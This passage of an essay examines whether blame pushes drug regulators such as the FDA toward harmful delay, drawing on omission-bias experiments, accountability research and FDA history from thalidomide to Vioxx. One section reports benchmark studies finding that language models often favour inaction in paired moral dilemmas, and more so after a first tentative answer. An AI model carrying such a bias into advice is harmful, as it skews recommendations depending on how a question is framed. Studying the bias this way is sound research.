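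For a regulator, the result of this test depends on whose absence people imagine. If a reviewer had stayed at home, the drug would have remained unapproved and the patient would have died anyway. But if the agency had never existed, the patient could have bought the drug. The FDA's free-market critics imagine the agency's absence, so they see delay as something the agency does to patients. People who take the law for granted will probably imagine the reviewer's absence and blame the disease for the death.

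The evidence is mixed on whether people judge harmful acts more harshly because they infer more intention from them. Spranca and colleagues ran a version of the tennis story in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of 33 subjects who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, 10 still thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was. People can therefore judge the act worse without perceiving a difference in intention, though fewer distinguished between the endings than in the original version. Jamison and colleagues found that people who read only one ending inferred more intention from an act than from an omission, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the accident story. This part of the effect should matter little for regulators, since hardly anyone believes that a reviewer wants to hurt patients,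 whether by approving a drug or by delaying it.

Jamison and colleagues also reported differences of 0.27 and 0.21 in perceived causation. But they measured this by asking whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which is closer to a question about foresight.

Handfield and colleagues favour an explanation based on norms. After the main game, 51 percent of players said it was fairer to punish people for pressing red, 30 percent thought both punishments equally fair, and 19 percent thought it fairer to punish people for not pressing green. These opinions predicted how players punished. In the statistical model, a player who saw the greatest possible difference in fairness would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, compared with 0.6 more for a player who saw no difference. Because players gave their opinions after the game, some may have been justifying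 what they had already done. In the follow-up, players' views about causation did not predict whom they punished, but with only 23 groups the experiment could easily have missed a connection.

If norms are the main cause of unequal blame, the inequality should shrink wherever people accept a duty to act.

### Duties, earlier failures and a disputed bias

A regulator has a duty to protect the public. *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996) reports three experiments that varied the relationship between the person responsible and the victim, such as whether they were friends or strangers, or whether one was the other's superior. When the role carried responsibility for the victim, people judged acts and omissions more alike, and could condemn the two about equally. Later work suggests that this may hold only in some cultures. The meta-analysis also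 found signs that responsibility matters, but it included too few studies to support a confident conclusion. A poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, also titled *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, puts a question mark after the suggestion that high responsibility weakens the asymmetry.

This is a problem for the critics' first proposition. An FDA reviewer is paid to decide on drugs, and a patient waiting for one depends on that decision much as a subordinate depends on a superior. One would then expect the public to blame a reviewer nearly as much for harmful delay as for harmful release, provided it knows about both. The critics could reply that people see the reviewer's duty more narrowly, as keeping dangerous drugs off the market, in which case a reviewer who delays a good drug has broken no rule. An experiment would decide between these views if it told people what a drug regulator's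 job requires and then asked them to judge both errors. The official in the brain damage experiment is only a rough substitute, because subjects were rating their own choices in that role.

People usually expect someone to regret a bad outcome more if it followed from action than from inaction. In 2002 the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues showed that this can reverse after an earlier failure. People expect more regret from a football coach who loses a match, changes nothing and loses again than from one who changes the team after a loss and loses again. By analogy, an agency already considered too slow might find another delay harder to defend than a risky approval.

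Jamison and colleagues found that people expected John and the witness to regret silence slightly more than an act, even though they judged the silence less harshly. One reason may be that people are less inclined to see remorse in those they condemn. Subjects may also have pictured John regretting that he had not done more to win.

The vaccination study has had its own critics. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether parents' reluctance reveals a general preference for inaction. Jamison and colleagues summarise several objections that they and others have made:

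- Some parents may refuse any option that could kill a child, whatever the alternative, so life-and-death choices are a poor test of a general tendency.
- Asking for the highest tolerable death rate requires a difficult calculation, and a parent's answer may differ from what he or she would choose if simply offered the vaccine.
- Several of the surveys relied on yes-or-no questions that could not cleanly separate a dislike of acting from other reasons for refusing.

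A survey about the whooping cough vaccine covered 103 readers of a magazine that had published articles on both sides of the controversy. The 43 who had refused the vaccine for their children, or would refuse it, were more likely than the others to believe that vaccinating was more dangerous than not vaccinating. Parents who believe this could refuse without any omission bias. But Baron and Ritov report that people whose answers showed the bias were also more likely to resist the vaccine, so mistaken beliefs may be only part of the explanation.

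Some philosophers also object to the word "bias". Spranca and colleagues assume that acts and omissions are morally equivalent when intentions, knowledge and consequences are the same. These philosophers disagree, and think a *w* of 2 could express a defensible view about killing. Their objection has less force when people decide only for themselves. A patient who accepts treatment wrongs nobody, and one who refuses it is worse off, with a 20 percent chance of brain damage instead of 15 percent. People also favored inaction in the patient's version of the experiment, but the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

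### Whether visible victims explain more

In almost all of these experiments, subjects learned whom an omission had harmed and what an action would have changed. The critics' second proposition depends on nobody being able to identify the victims of delay, and the experiments remove that condition. Spranca and colleagues observe that some of the difference may be greater outside the laboratory, where nobody supplies this information. The laboratory averages may therefore understate how unequal blame is in practice.

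Peter DeScioli and colleagues, whose work Handfield and colleagues discuss, argue that people condemn omissions less because omissions are usually hard to prove. For example, an air traffic controller who gives a pilot a false message leaves a recording, but one who gives no warning may have been unconscious. When DeScioli and colleagues described omissions that left physical evidence, subjects condemned them more, and much of the difference in condemnation between acts and omissions disappeared. A formal refusal by the FDA leaves similar evidence because it records what the agency decided and when, although it does not show which patients would have lived with approval.

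More information can also discourage action. In another vaccination experiment, subjects accepted less risk from the vaccine when the decision-maker would later learn how the choice had turned out, apparently because they anticipated regret. This seems to conflict with Leaver's model, in which officials show no bias if every error comes to light. But the commissioners in her model care about their reputations, whereas a parent who fears regret may avoid acting even if nobody else is watching.

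Researchers have separately tested whether people care more about one identified victim than about many anonymous ones. In the best-known experiment, which Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people gave more to charity after reading about one hungry girl, named and pictured, than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. However, a 2016 meta-analysis found only a very small average effect, and a much larger replication of the 2007 experiment found no difference in donations between the girl and the statistics.

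These failures weaken the idea that a front-page photograph moves people far more than a reliable death toll would. They weaken the critics' second proposition less, because donors in these experiments knew that millions of people were hungry, whereas the public often does not know that a delayed drug would have saved anyone. The experiments also measured generosity, and willingness to help a victim may depend on different factors than willingness to punish an official. The simpler claim that people cannot blame an official for deaths they have never heard of remains plausible.

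None of the subjects in these studies had a career at stake. Tetlock and Boettger's experiments are closer to an official's situation, because participants had to justify their decisions to others.

### Omission bias in language models

Officials and companies may increasingly ask AI systems for advice about such decisions, so it matters whether the systems share the bias. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could pick it up from the human writing they learn from. A model's advice against approving a drug isn't enough to show the bias, because the advice may reflect an unfavorable assessment of the drug.

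In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ask models about each dilemma twice, reversing the default the second time. In one example, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured. In the first version, a friend who can kill it humanely is waiting for your go-ahead, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to intervene. A model that favors ending the deer's suffering should answer yes and then no, while one that opposes killing it should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times lets the deer live in one case and die in the other, and its answers agree only in that you do nothing. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias and two yeses as the opposite, action bias.

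Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, contains 218 such pairs. To find hard cases, they had a language model answer 657 pairs from the standpoints of five moral philosophies, and kept those on which at least two philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight models then answered without any assigned philosophy. On average, they chose inaction in both versions of 30 percent of the dilemmas. The rate ranged from 6 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for the small Gemma 3 12B. Random samples from all 657 pairs gave an average of about 17 percent, so the 30 percent figure would be too high for ordinary dilemmas.

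Larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. For example, the rate was 49 percent for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11 percent for the large one. The size comparison covers only three pairs of models, however, and Lee and colleagues caution that differences in training may also have contributed. Gemini's low score is less impressive because it chose action in both versions 23 percent of the time. Five additional models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, chose inaction in both versions of 6 to 25 percent of the dilemmas.

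The instructions given to a model made a large difference. The table shows averages for the original eight models.

| Instruction to the model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
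| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Reasoning reduced omission bias when it came before any answer, but more reasoning made the bias worse when a model first had to give a tentative answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reasoning then served to justify an initial preference for inaction. Even the helpful instructions replaced some omission bias with action bias.

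Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) had earlier used the same method of paired questions and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, but they used only 13 pairs of stories and tested only a few families of models. Lee and colleagues tested models on many more dilemmas but did not test people, so we cannot tell from their percentages whether the models are more biased than the officials they might advise.

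Their design also has a weakness. Doing nothing always corresponds to the answer "no", so a model that tends to say no would get the same score as one that is biased against acting. Rewording half the questions so that "yes" meant doing nothing would distinguish the two biases.

Either tendency would distort advice to a regulator, and the direction would depend on the default. The same model could recommend against approving a new drug and against stopping an equally risky product that was about to go on sale. A regulator could check for this by asking both whether to allow a product and whether to stop it before relying on the answer.

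## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

The critics' fourth proposition is that officials respond to blame by delaying too much. This is a claim about what officials do when they know that others will judge them, so asking people how they would judge an official cannot test it. Psychologists who study accountability lead some subjects to expect that they will have to justify a decision, and compare them with subjects who do not expect this. One of these experiments was about drug approval.

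### New drugs and drugs already on sale

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) asked subjects whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied the risk of side effects, the expected benefits, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether subjects felt accountable for their answers.

Subjects were more willing to accept a drug if its risks were lower or its benefits greater. But they tolerated less risk from a drug that was not yet on the market, and accountability made this reluctance stronger. Accountable subjects who faced a new drug with a moderate or high risk were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more lives than it would take.

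Tetlock and Boettger think two causes reinforced each other. One is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. People usually measure losses from the current situation, so they count deaths from a new drug as losses and the lives it saves only as gains. The other is a wish to avoid blame from the identifiable group that a change would hurt.

Both causes favor whatever is already in place, so they would make an accountable official slow to approve a new drug and slow to withdraw an old one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that the FDA is slow to withdraw drugs as well as to approve them. They argue that the agency hesitates to admit past errors, and that patients who already take a drug may want to keep it even when new evidence weighs against it.

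When the accountable subjects faced a risky new drug, they thought in a more complex way, which in this research means recognising competing considerations and weighing them against each other, so their delays were not careless. Postponing a decision can be sensible for a real regulator, as it is in Carpenter's model. Passing the decision to a colleague is harder to defend, since it produces no new information about the drug.

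People seem to hand off decisions more readily when someone else will bear the consequences. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Mary Steffel and her collaborators on choices such as hotels, meals and business decisions. People were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing decision when they were choosing for someone else, as drug reviewers always are.

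Tetlock and Boettger were cautious about calling their subjects biased, because a choice can look irrational within one ethical or political framework and reasonable within another. For example, someone who believes that a government may not expose one group to death to save a larger one could defend refusing the new drug. This defence works less well for the subjects who postponed the decision or passed it to someone else, because they took no position on the drug.

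### Ninety-one judges and an uncertain risk

In a study published in 1999, Viscusi asked 91 state judges to imagine that they ran a pharmaceutical company and had to choose between two drugs used in CAT scans. The old drug had a well-established 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a patient. The new one worked equally well and cost the same, and the best estimate of its risk was 1 in 150,000. However, some scientists thought its risk was zero, and others thought it could be as high as 1 in 50,000.

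In three million scans, the old drug would kill about 30 people. The new one would be expected to kill 20, but the true figure could be anywhere from none to 60. Even so, 57 percent of the judges chose the old drug. When Viscusi asked why, they mainly answered that a drug with known properties carried less risk of liability.

Difficulty in identifying victims cannot explain this result, because a death from the old drug would be as easy to identify as a death from the new one. The judges apparently expected courts to be more forgiving of a familiar risk. They were in a good position to know, and their own behavior somewhat supports that expectation. Viscusi, in *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, reports that judges showed a form of hindsight bias when they assessed risks in accident cases. Knowing that an accident had happened made it seem more predictable than it had been.

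However, the study did not vary the threat of liability, and the judges gave their reasons after choosing. Some of the judges might have preferred the old drug anyway, since people also avoid unknown probabilities in simple betting games, where nobody can sue them. A 1986 experiment by Curley and colleagues provides better evidence that accountability contributes to this avoidance. Tetlock and Mellers cite it in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* as showing that accountability can make people avoid uncertain odds rather indiscriminately.

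The judges were also playing the part of a company, and patients can sue a company but not an FDA reviewer. The closest evidence about the reviewers is an anecdote. In the early 1980s, Viscusi and Zeckhauser taught a course on decision analysis to FDA officials and asked why they did not want to base decisions on their own best estimates of an uncertain risk. The most common answer was that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give no count of the answers and were recalling the conversation about thirty years later, but the answer they report matches the fear that critics attribute to FDA officials.

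### When accountability improves a decision

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and found that the effects of accountability depend heavily on who asks for an explanation, when, and about what. Accountability does not always make people more timid or less accurate. Tetlock and Mellers list benefits that include more realistic estimates of probability and more attention to evidence against one's own view. The harms they list include continuing to invest in a failing project.

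In an interview for Beck's *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the forms that do, people learn beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions. They respect the audience but do not know what it thinks, and they are under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that people who know their audience's views and have not yet committed to a position will take the easy course of adopting one the audience will accept. People who have already committed to a position tend to look for reasons why they were right.

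FDA reviewers meet the first condition, since they know from the start that Congress and the press may ask questions. It is less clear that they meet the second. If the critics are right, reviewers can easily guess that their audience will be angrier about a harmful drug than about the lack of a helpful one, so they will probably conform to that view. An agency that has already refused a drug also has a position to defend, which could make it slow to reverse the decision when better data arrive.

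Accountability can also make people give too much weight to information of little value. Irrelevant details tend to make people's predictions less extreme, even when the relevant evidence is strong. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found in *Accountability* that this error was larger among people who felt accountable. A reviewer with the same tendency might let many marginal findings reduce their confidence in a clear result from a good trial.

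### Answering for the result or for the method

People may have to answer for how their decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they made them (process accountability). A drug reviewer would answer for what happened to patients under outcome accountability, and for the quality of the review under process accountability.

Process accountability, which means judging people on how they decide rather than on the results, does better in most laboratory experiments. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) cites studies in which it led people to search for information more thoroughly and to be less attached to failing investments. One explanation is that people who will be judged on results alone become anxious without learning how to do better.

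Patil and colleagues doubt that these findings carry over to real organisations. Experimenters usually didn't tell subjects what counted as a good method, which encouraged them to consider every side. An organisation normally has approved procedures, and employees can satisfy it by following even poor ones. Experimenters may also have treated the process group with more respect by interviewing them about their reasoning, while the outcome group only received a bonus for good results.

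*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two systems over a much longer period. For ten months in 2014 and 2015, 1,850 volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether a European Union country would report a case of Ebola by a given date. All took the same forecasting training before Chang and colleagues randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their method, or both equally.

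Half of each score in the process group came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and reading relevant news. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of the participants' written explanations.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale from 0, which is perfect, to 2. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages:

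| What forecasters answered for | Average error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 |
| Both equally | 0.297 |
| Method | 0.330 |

On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the correct one a probability of about 63 percent would score 0.277, and one who gave it about 59 percent would score 0.330. The gap between the groups was therefore modest. Among individual forecasters, the outcome and process groups did about equally well on the tournament's early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones.

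Forecasters in a separate group with no accountability did much worse. Their error was 0.411, against 0.282 for the outcome group that Chang and colleagues compared them with. This comparison is less reliable because the forecasters without accountability also had no training, and Chang and colleagues did not consider the two groups well matched. The lack of training probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters who were held accountable for their accuracy did as well as trained ones.

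Process accountability had one clear advantage in that its forecasters wrote more persuasive explanations. These led readers to change their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the outcome group. In all groups, about 85 percent of these changes made the reader more accurate. An agency in which many people contribute to one decision might value persuasive explanations more than a small gain in individual accuracy.

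### Reviewing a decision to delay

The forecasters eventually learned the answer to every question, and those held accountable for accuracy received a new score about three times a month. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for people with fewer chances to learn from feedback. Drug reviewers have far fewer, and most of those concern approvals, because wrongful refusals seldom come to light. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar problem in intelligence work, where nobody can check a forecast about a policy that the government never adopts.

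Outcome accountability would therefore encourage delay if superiors counted only the approvals that went wrong, but they could also count the ones that went well. An official who gains a point for approving a good drug, loses a point for approving a bad one, and gets nothing for withholding either does best by approving any drug that is more likely to be good than bad. This is also the best rule for society when a bad drug would do as much harm as a good one would do benefit. Superiors can use this system without observing the results of refusals, but they must give as much credit for a success as blame for a failure, and an approved drug that keeps working attracts little attention.

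*Why Blame?* (Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini, 2013) reports an experiment in which one student chose for another between a sure payment and a lottery, such as $9 or a 25 percent chance of $30. Everyone then watched the die roll that decided the lottery, even if the first student had turned it down, so they could see whether the cautious choice had lost the second student money. The second student could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the first student and a randomly chosen third person.

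When the first student had taken the sure payment, the second student paid them less if the lottery would have won. The difference was statistically significant in six of the seven rounds with enough data. The second student had received the same amount either way, and the only difference was what they knew they had missed. This supports the critics' view that cautious officials escape blame because nobody can see the losses their caution causes. It also supports Leaver's prediction that the bias depends on which errors come to light.

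But the first student had no control over the die, so the second was punishing bad luck. If the public could see the results of every delay, it might also punish officials whose caution had been reasonable. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, found a similar disregard for the odds in judgments about terrorism. On a scale from 0 to 6, 111 students blamed the government more for failing to stop an attack with a hijacked plane (3.5) than one with a truck bomb (2.9). The attacks killed equal numbers of people, and the students thought the truck bomb was more likely. In later studies, people who were told how likely each attack was used this information when deciding which attacks the government should spend money preventing, but not when assigning blame after one had happened.

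Process accountability avoids some of these problems because an official can explain a delay as fully as an approval, and a superior can judge the explanation before anyone knows the result. But the approved procedure may itself favor delay if reviewers treat every request for another trial as diligence. To be fair, they would also have to ask how many patients the official expected to die during that trial, and whether its results were likely to change the decision.

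Even a fair system of blame would not by itself help officials tell good drugs from bad ones. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) call it "accountability ping-pong" when critics attack an agency first for one error and then for the opposite one. Critics blamed American intelligence agencies for missing the September 11 attacks, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an agency in this position tends to change how much evidence it requires before raising an alarm, without getting better at judging the evidence. They admit that nobody had measured the agencies' accuracy well enough to know how much it could improve.

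A strict drug agency that reviews 100 good drugs and 100 bad ones might approve 60 of the good and 10 of the bad. Under pressure to move faster, but with the same skill, it might approve 85 of the good and 30 of the bad. If a bad drug does as much harm as a good one does good, the faster policy is slightly better, with a net gain of 55 instead of 50. If a bad drug does three times as much harm, the strict policy has a net gain of 30 and the faster one has a net loss of 5. To approve 85 good drugs and only 10 bad ones, the agency would need better evidence or better judgment.

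## What FDA officials have been punished for

Frances Kelsey's caution mostly brought her trouble until July 1962, when a *Washington Post* story by Morton Mintz made her famous for keeping thalidomide off the American market. She had joined the FDA in August 1960, and thalidomide was one of her first assignments. The William S. Merrell Company, which wanted to sell the drug, contacted the agency about fifty times and complained about her to her superiors. President Kennedy gave her a medal three weeks after Mintz's story.

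The medal is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. Thalidomide was dangerous, so Kelsey was right to withhold it, and her case cannot show what happens to an official who withholds a good drug. It may still have made later reviewers more cautious. In the earlier example, the selfish official expected 0.8 of a sanction for a harmful release and 0.1 for a harmful delay, which gave a release threshold of 0.89. If withholding a bad drug also brings praise worth 0.2 of a sanction, the threshold rises to 1.0/1.1, or about 0.91. If approving a good drug brings that praise instead, the threshold falls to 0.8/1.1, or about 0.73. On these figures, failing to honour the reviewers of drugs that worked affected the threshold more than honouring Kelsey did.

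### The Senate hearing of August 1974

The most quoted evidence about sanctions comes from Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner from 1973 to 1976, who said that no congressional committee had ever investigated a failure to approve a new drug, but that hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. The remark more probably comes from a speech he gave to the National Press Club in October 1974 than from his Senate testimony that August, which writers often give as the source. It is not in his opening statement to the senators or in the longer statement he submitted in writing, both of which are in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry 1973-74* (1974).

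The August hearing is a partial exception to the remark. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired it, opened by describing critics who thought the agency's slowness deprived Americans of treatments that other countries already had, and others who thought the agency let unsafe and ineffective drugs through. Kennedy's staff had told Schmidt that the subject was drug lag, and Schmidt brought a thirty-page statement about it.

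Kennedy also asked drug industry witnesses which important medicines were sold abroad but not in the United States. They named several, including clonidine for high blood pressure, and he said he would send their list to the FDA for comment. One of them, Murray Weiner, was a vice president of Merrell National Laboratories, the successor to the company that had tried to sell thalidomide. He told the senators that inaction also carried risks.

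But the main subject shifted from drug lag to the FDA's treatment of its employees. On the first day, Kennedy questioned ten FDA employees and one former employee, all under subpoena. By his summary, they said that managers had harassed them when they made decisions against the drug industry's interests. They described papers taken from their files, orders to change memoranda, and transfers to jobs outside their training. They also said that nobody had questioned their judgment when they approved a drug, only when they rejected one. Schmidt put his statement on drug lag into the record and spent the session answering these charges.

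One of the eleven was John Nestor, a children's heart specialist. Kennedy praised his earlier work on MER/29, a cholesterol drug that Merrell had withdrawn in 1962 because it caused cataracts. Nestor said he had not done three months' work in two years. Schmidt replied that he was shocked to hear it, and the room laughed. He added that it made him wonder about the individual, and Kennedy said it made him wonder about the agency. Citeline's obituary of Schmidt, *Former FDA Commissioner Alexander "Mac" Schmidt (1930-1991)*, suggests that his wit may have led Kennedy to treat him more roughly.

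If the eleven were right, the FDA was punishing reviewers for holding drugs back, the opposite of what its free-market critics describe. The testimony cannot show how common this was, because Kennedy's staff chose the witnesses after searching the agency's files for weeks. Schmidt said that the agency had already formally investigated at least two of the charges and promised to look into the rest. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, employees' complaints to Congress were already causing controversy when Schmidt took office.

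Schmidt and his head of drug review, Richard Crout, denied that the agency had a double standard. Crout said that approvals and refusals now went through the same steps and that he sent more than half of both back for further work. He conceded that in the 1960s only the commissioner could sign an approval, while a medical officer or division director could sign a refusal. That made refusing a drug easier than approving it, and companies responded by appealing directly to the commissioner.

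Crout also said that refusals could still mean more work for a reviewer than approvals. A refusal letter had to list every deficiency and could face a legal challenge, whereas an approval letter was easy to write. Companies contested refusals, so managers looked at them again. A reviewer who wanted to avoid extra work and disputes might therefore have preferred to approve.

An FDA manager had more to fear from approving a drug than from withholding approval. Crout said it was "completely stupid" to think that officials known to the public wanted another thalidomide on their consciences. Schmidt promised in a written statement that in difficult decisions the agency would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". He cited the absence of any major drug disaster since 1962 as evidence that the law was working.

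The reviewers' complaints and the managers' fears are compatible because the two groups faced pressure from different people. A company could make trouble for a reviewer through the reviewer's superiors, while Congress and the press mostly targeted the superiors themselves. At the FDA, one official could make a decision and another take the blame for it, and the two could want different things. The Friedmans imagined a single official in both roles.

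### One drug and both complaints

Propranolol, a heart drug, drew both complaints within a few months. The FDA had already approved it for other conditions when an advisory committee recommended in 1970 against adding angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The committee was worried about heart failure and thought the evidence of benefit was too weak. Doctors prescribed it for angina anyway. In April 1973 the committee voted four to one to mention angina on the label with restrictions, and the FDA agreed that September.

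In March 1974 a House subcommittee demanded to know which well-controlled trials supported the decision. Crout replied with a memorandum listing 13 adequate trials and nine with minor flaws. Twenty of the 22 favoured the drug. He admitted that he had not written down his reasons at the time, because he was only agreeing with his staff. That summer, by Schmidt's account, a cardiologist attacked the FDA in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for keeping blood pressure drugs, including propranolol, off the market. A week or so later, witnesses at Kennedy's hearing criticised the FDA for approving propranolol.

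The delay led to an editorial, while the approval led to what Crout described as five days on the issue at the House hearing, a long memorandum and then more questions from the Senate. This fits Schmidt's remark much better than Kennedy's opening statement does. It also shows how a sanction can encourage delay without ending anyone's career, since an official who had to reconstruct the reasons for one approval will probably want more documentation before the next.

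### Attention to drug lag

Criticism of delay did reach the public. In October 1973 *Reader's Digest*, one of the most widely read magazines in the country, ran an article called "The Medicines We Need - But Can't Have". Business Week's *The hidden cost of drug safety* (1977) reported evidence that FDA rules were harming the industry. In 1978 Congress considered a bill to rewrite the drug laws, and the Heritage Foundation's commentary on it, *The Drug Regulation Act*, described patients travelling abroad for medicines. It also claimed that only the United States required its government to find a drug effective before patients could use it, although Schmidt had told the Senate in 1974 that Britain and other countries were adopting the same rule.

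Even if Congress had never investigated delays in drug approval by 1974, it had by 1980. A House subcommittee held hearings on slow approval in 1979, and in 1980 Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office reported that the process delayed important drugs. British regulators had told the auditors that they could approve drugs sooner partly because they trusted their system for monitoring drugs already on sale.

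Congress continued to investigate approvals, however. In 1983 a House committee published a report on the FDA's deficiencies in regulating Oraflex, an arthritis drug that its maker had withdrawn the previous year after reports of deaths. The same committee later reported on the antidepressant Merital. Unlike the inquiries into drug lag, which mostly concerned the approval system, these inquiries were about particular drugs.

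Henry Miller, the former insulin reviewer, wrote for the Hoover Institution that more than a hundred studies, inquiries and hearings had documented the harm done by the existing system. He counted nine major reports or sets of recommendations from 1982 to 1992 alone. But he also wrote that congressional oversight rarely focuses on wrongful delays, because injured patients make for more exciting hearings. Both statements can be true if inquiries into approvals found people to blame, while those into delay ended in recommendations.

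Neither Miller's total nor Schmidt's remark is a systematic count. To test the claim, a count would have to record whether each hearing dealt with a particular drug, whether it named an official, and what happened to that official afterwards. It would also have to account for how often the FDA makes each kind of error. If the FDA wrongly delays ten drugs for each one it wrongly approves, equal numbers of hearings on the two errors would mean that a wrongful approval was ten times as likely as a wrongful delay to lead to a hearing.

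Miller's examples vary in strength. He cites the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which the FDA approved before anyone knew that it could cause temporary paralysis. After the vaccination programme, the incoming Carter administration replaced David Sencer, who had promoted it as head of the Centers for Disease Control. But Sencer was not an FDA official, and new administrations often replace agency heads.

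Miller's example of unpunished caution is the FDA's response to the 1999 death of a patient in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The agency stopped that trial, the university's other gene therapy studies, and similar experiments elsewhere, including two on cancer by the company Schering-Plough. Miller considers this an overreaction because nobody had yet established the cause of death. But investigators also found that the Pennsylvania researchers had broken the trial's safety rules, so it is hard to say how much of the caution was excessive. Critics of delay often face this difficulty, because they have to show that the delay was a mistake before they can ask why nobody was punished for it.

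### Patients who made delay visible

AIDS activists made the people harmed by delay visible by presenting themselves as its future victims. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand people surrounded FDA headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and the police arrested about 175 of them. Some protesters lay on the ground under cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for their deaths. Television viewers could see patients who might die waiting for a drug, even though nobody could know which drug would have saved which patient.

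Rules issued later that month allowed the FDA to work with companies earlier and to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after two stages of human trials instead of the usual three. In 1992 the agency added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, while it runs further trials. The protest doesn't fully explain these changes, because the FDA had already approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in March 1987 after a review of less than four months, and had loosened the rules on access to experimental drugs that same year.

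In the threshold model, the activists raised the probability that an official would be punished for harmful delay. If that probability rises from 10 to 60 percent while the probability for harmful release stays at 80, the selfish official's threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. Miller concedes that AIDS groups could force the agency to hurry, but he regards this as another failure, because officials who want to avoid bad news coverage will favor patients with skilled advocates over patients with more serious needs.

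Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, had similar success with eteplirsen. The main trial by its maker, Sarepta, had only 12 boys. Treated boys had about 0.9 percent of the normal amount of dystrophin, the protein they lacked. In April 2016 hundreds of people came to a meeting of the FDA's outside advisers, and dozens of families and patients spoke in favour of the drug. The advisers narrowly voted against it. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug center, approved it in September over her reviewers' objections.

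Ellis Unger, one of the senior officials who disagreed, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand. Ronald Farkas, a reviewer whom families had criticised for doubting the evidence, left the agency shortly before the approval, though this does not prove that anyone forced him out. The case shows that an official who withholds a drug can face opposition from patients' families as well as from a manufacturer the public can dismiss as greedy.

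Senators have also punished delay directly. In 2005 Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray blocked a vote on Lester Crawford, the nominee for commissioner, because the FDA kept postponing a decision on selling the emergency contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. They lifted the block when the administration promised a decision by September. The agency then postponed the decision again, and the two senators blocked the next nominee until the FDA approved nonprescription sales to adults in August 2006. Here the people who wanted faster approval were well organised and had allies who could block an official's confirmation.

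### Vioxx and Aduhelm

Crawford was also acting commissioner when Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after five years on sale, when a trial confirmed the danger to the heart. That November, David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx. Graham said his managers had pressed him to soften his findings. If he was right, the person at the agency who suffered most visibly was again someone who had warned against a drug.

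President Bush nevertheless nominated Crawford for the permanent post a few months later, and the Senate confirmed him in July 2005. Some senators objected to his record on drug safety, but it was the delay over Plan B that held up the vote. He resigned two months after his confirmation and later pleaded guilty to charges involving shares he had owned in companies the FDA regulated.

Congress responded to Vioxx by giving the FDA more power. A 2007 law let the agency order companies to change labels and run safety studies after approval. Even while Congress was looking for someone to blame, it heard about the harm caution could do. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-67*, from 2005, a speaker warned that changes to the safety system should not unduly reduce patients' access to medicines, and said that benefits and risks should be weighed together.

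Some reviewers had complained before Vioxx that the agency was approving too many drugs. Lurie and Wolfe, two doctors at the consumer group Public Citizen, reported in 1998 that FDA medical officers thought standards had fallen. In 1992 Congress had let the agency charge companies for reviews, and in 1997 it had passed measures to speed approval. The reviewers' complaint resembles the one Kennedy heard in 1974, though it doesn't settle whether faster review made drugs less safe.

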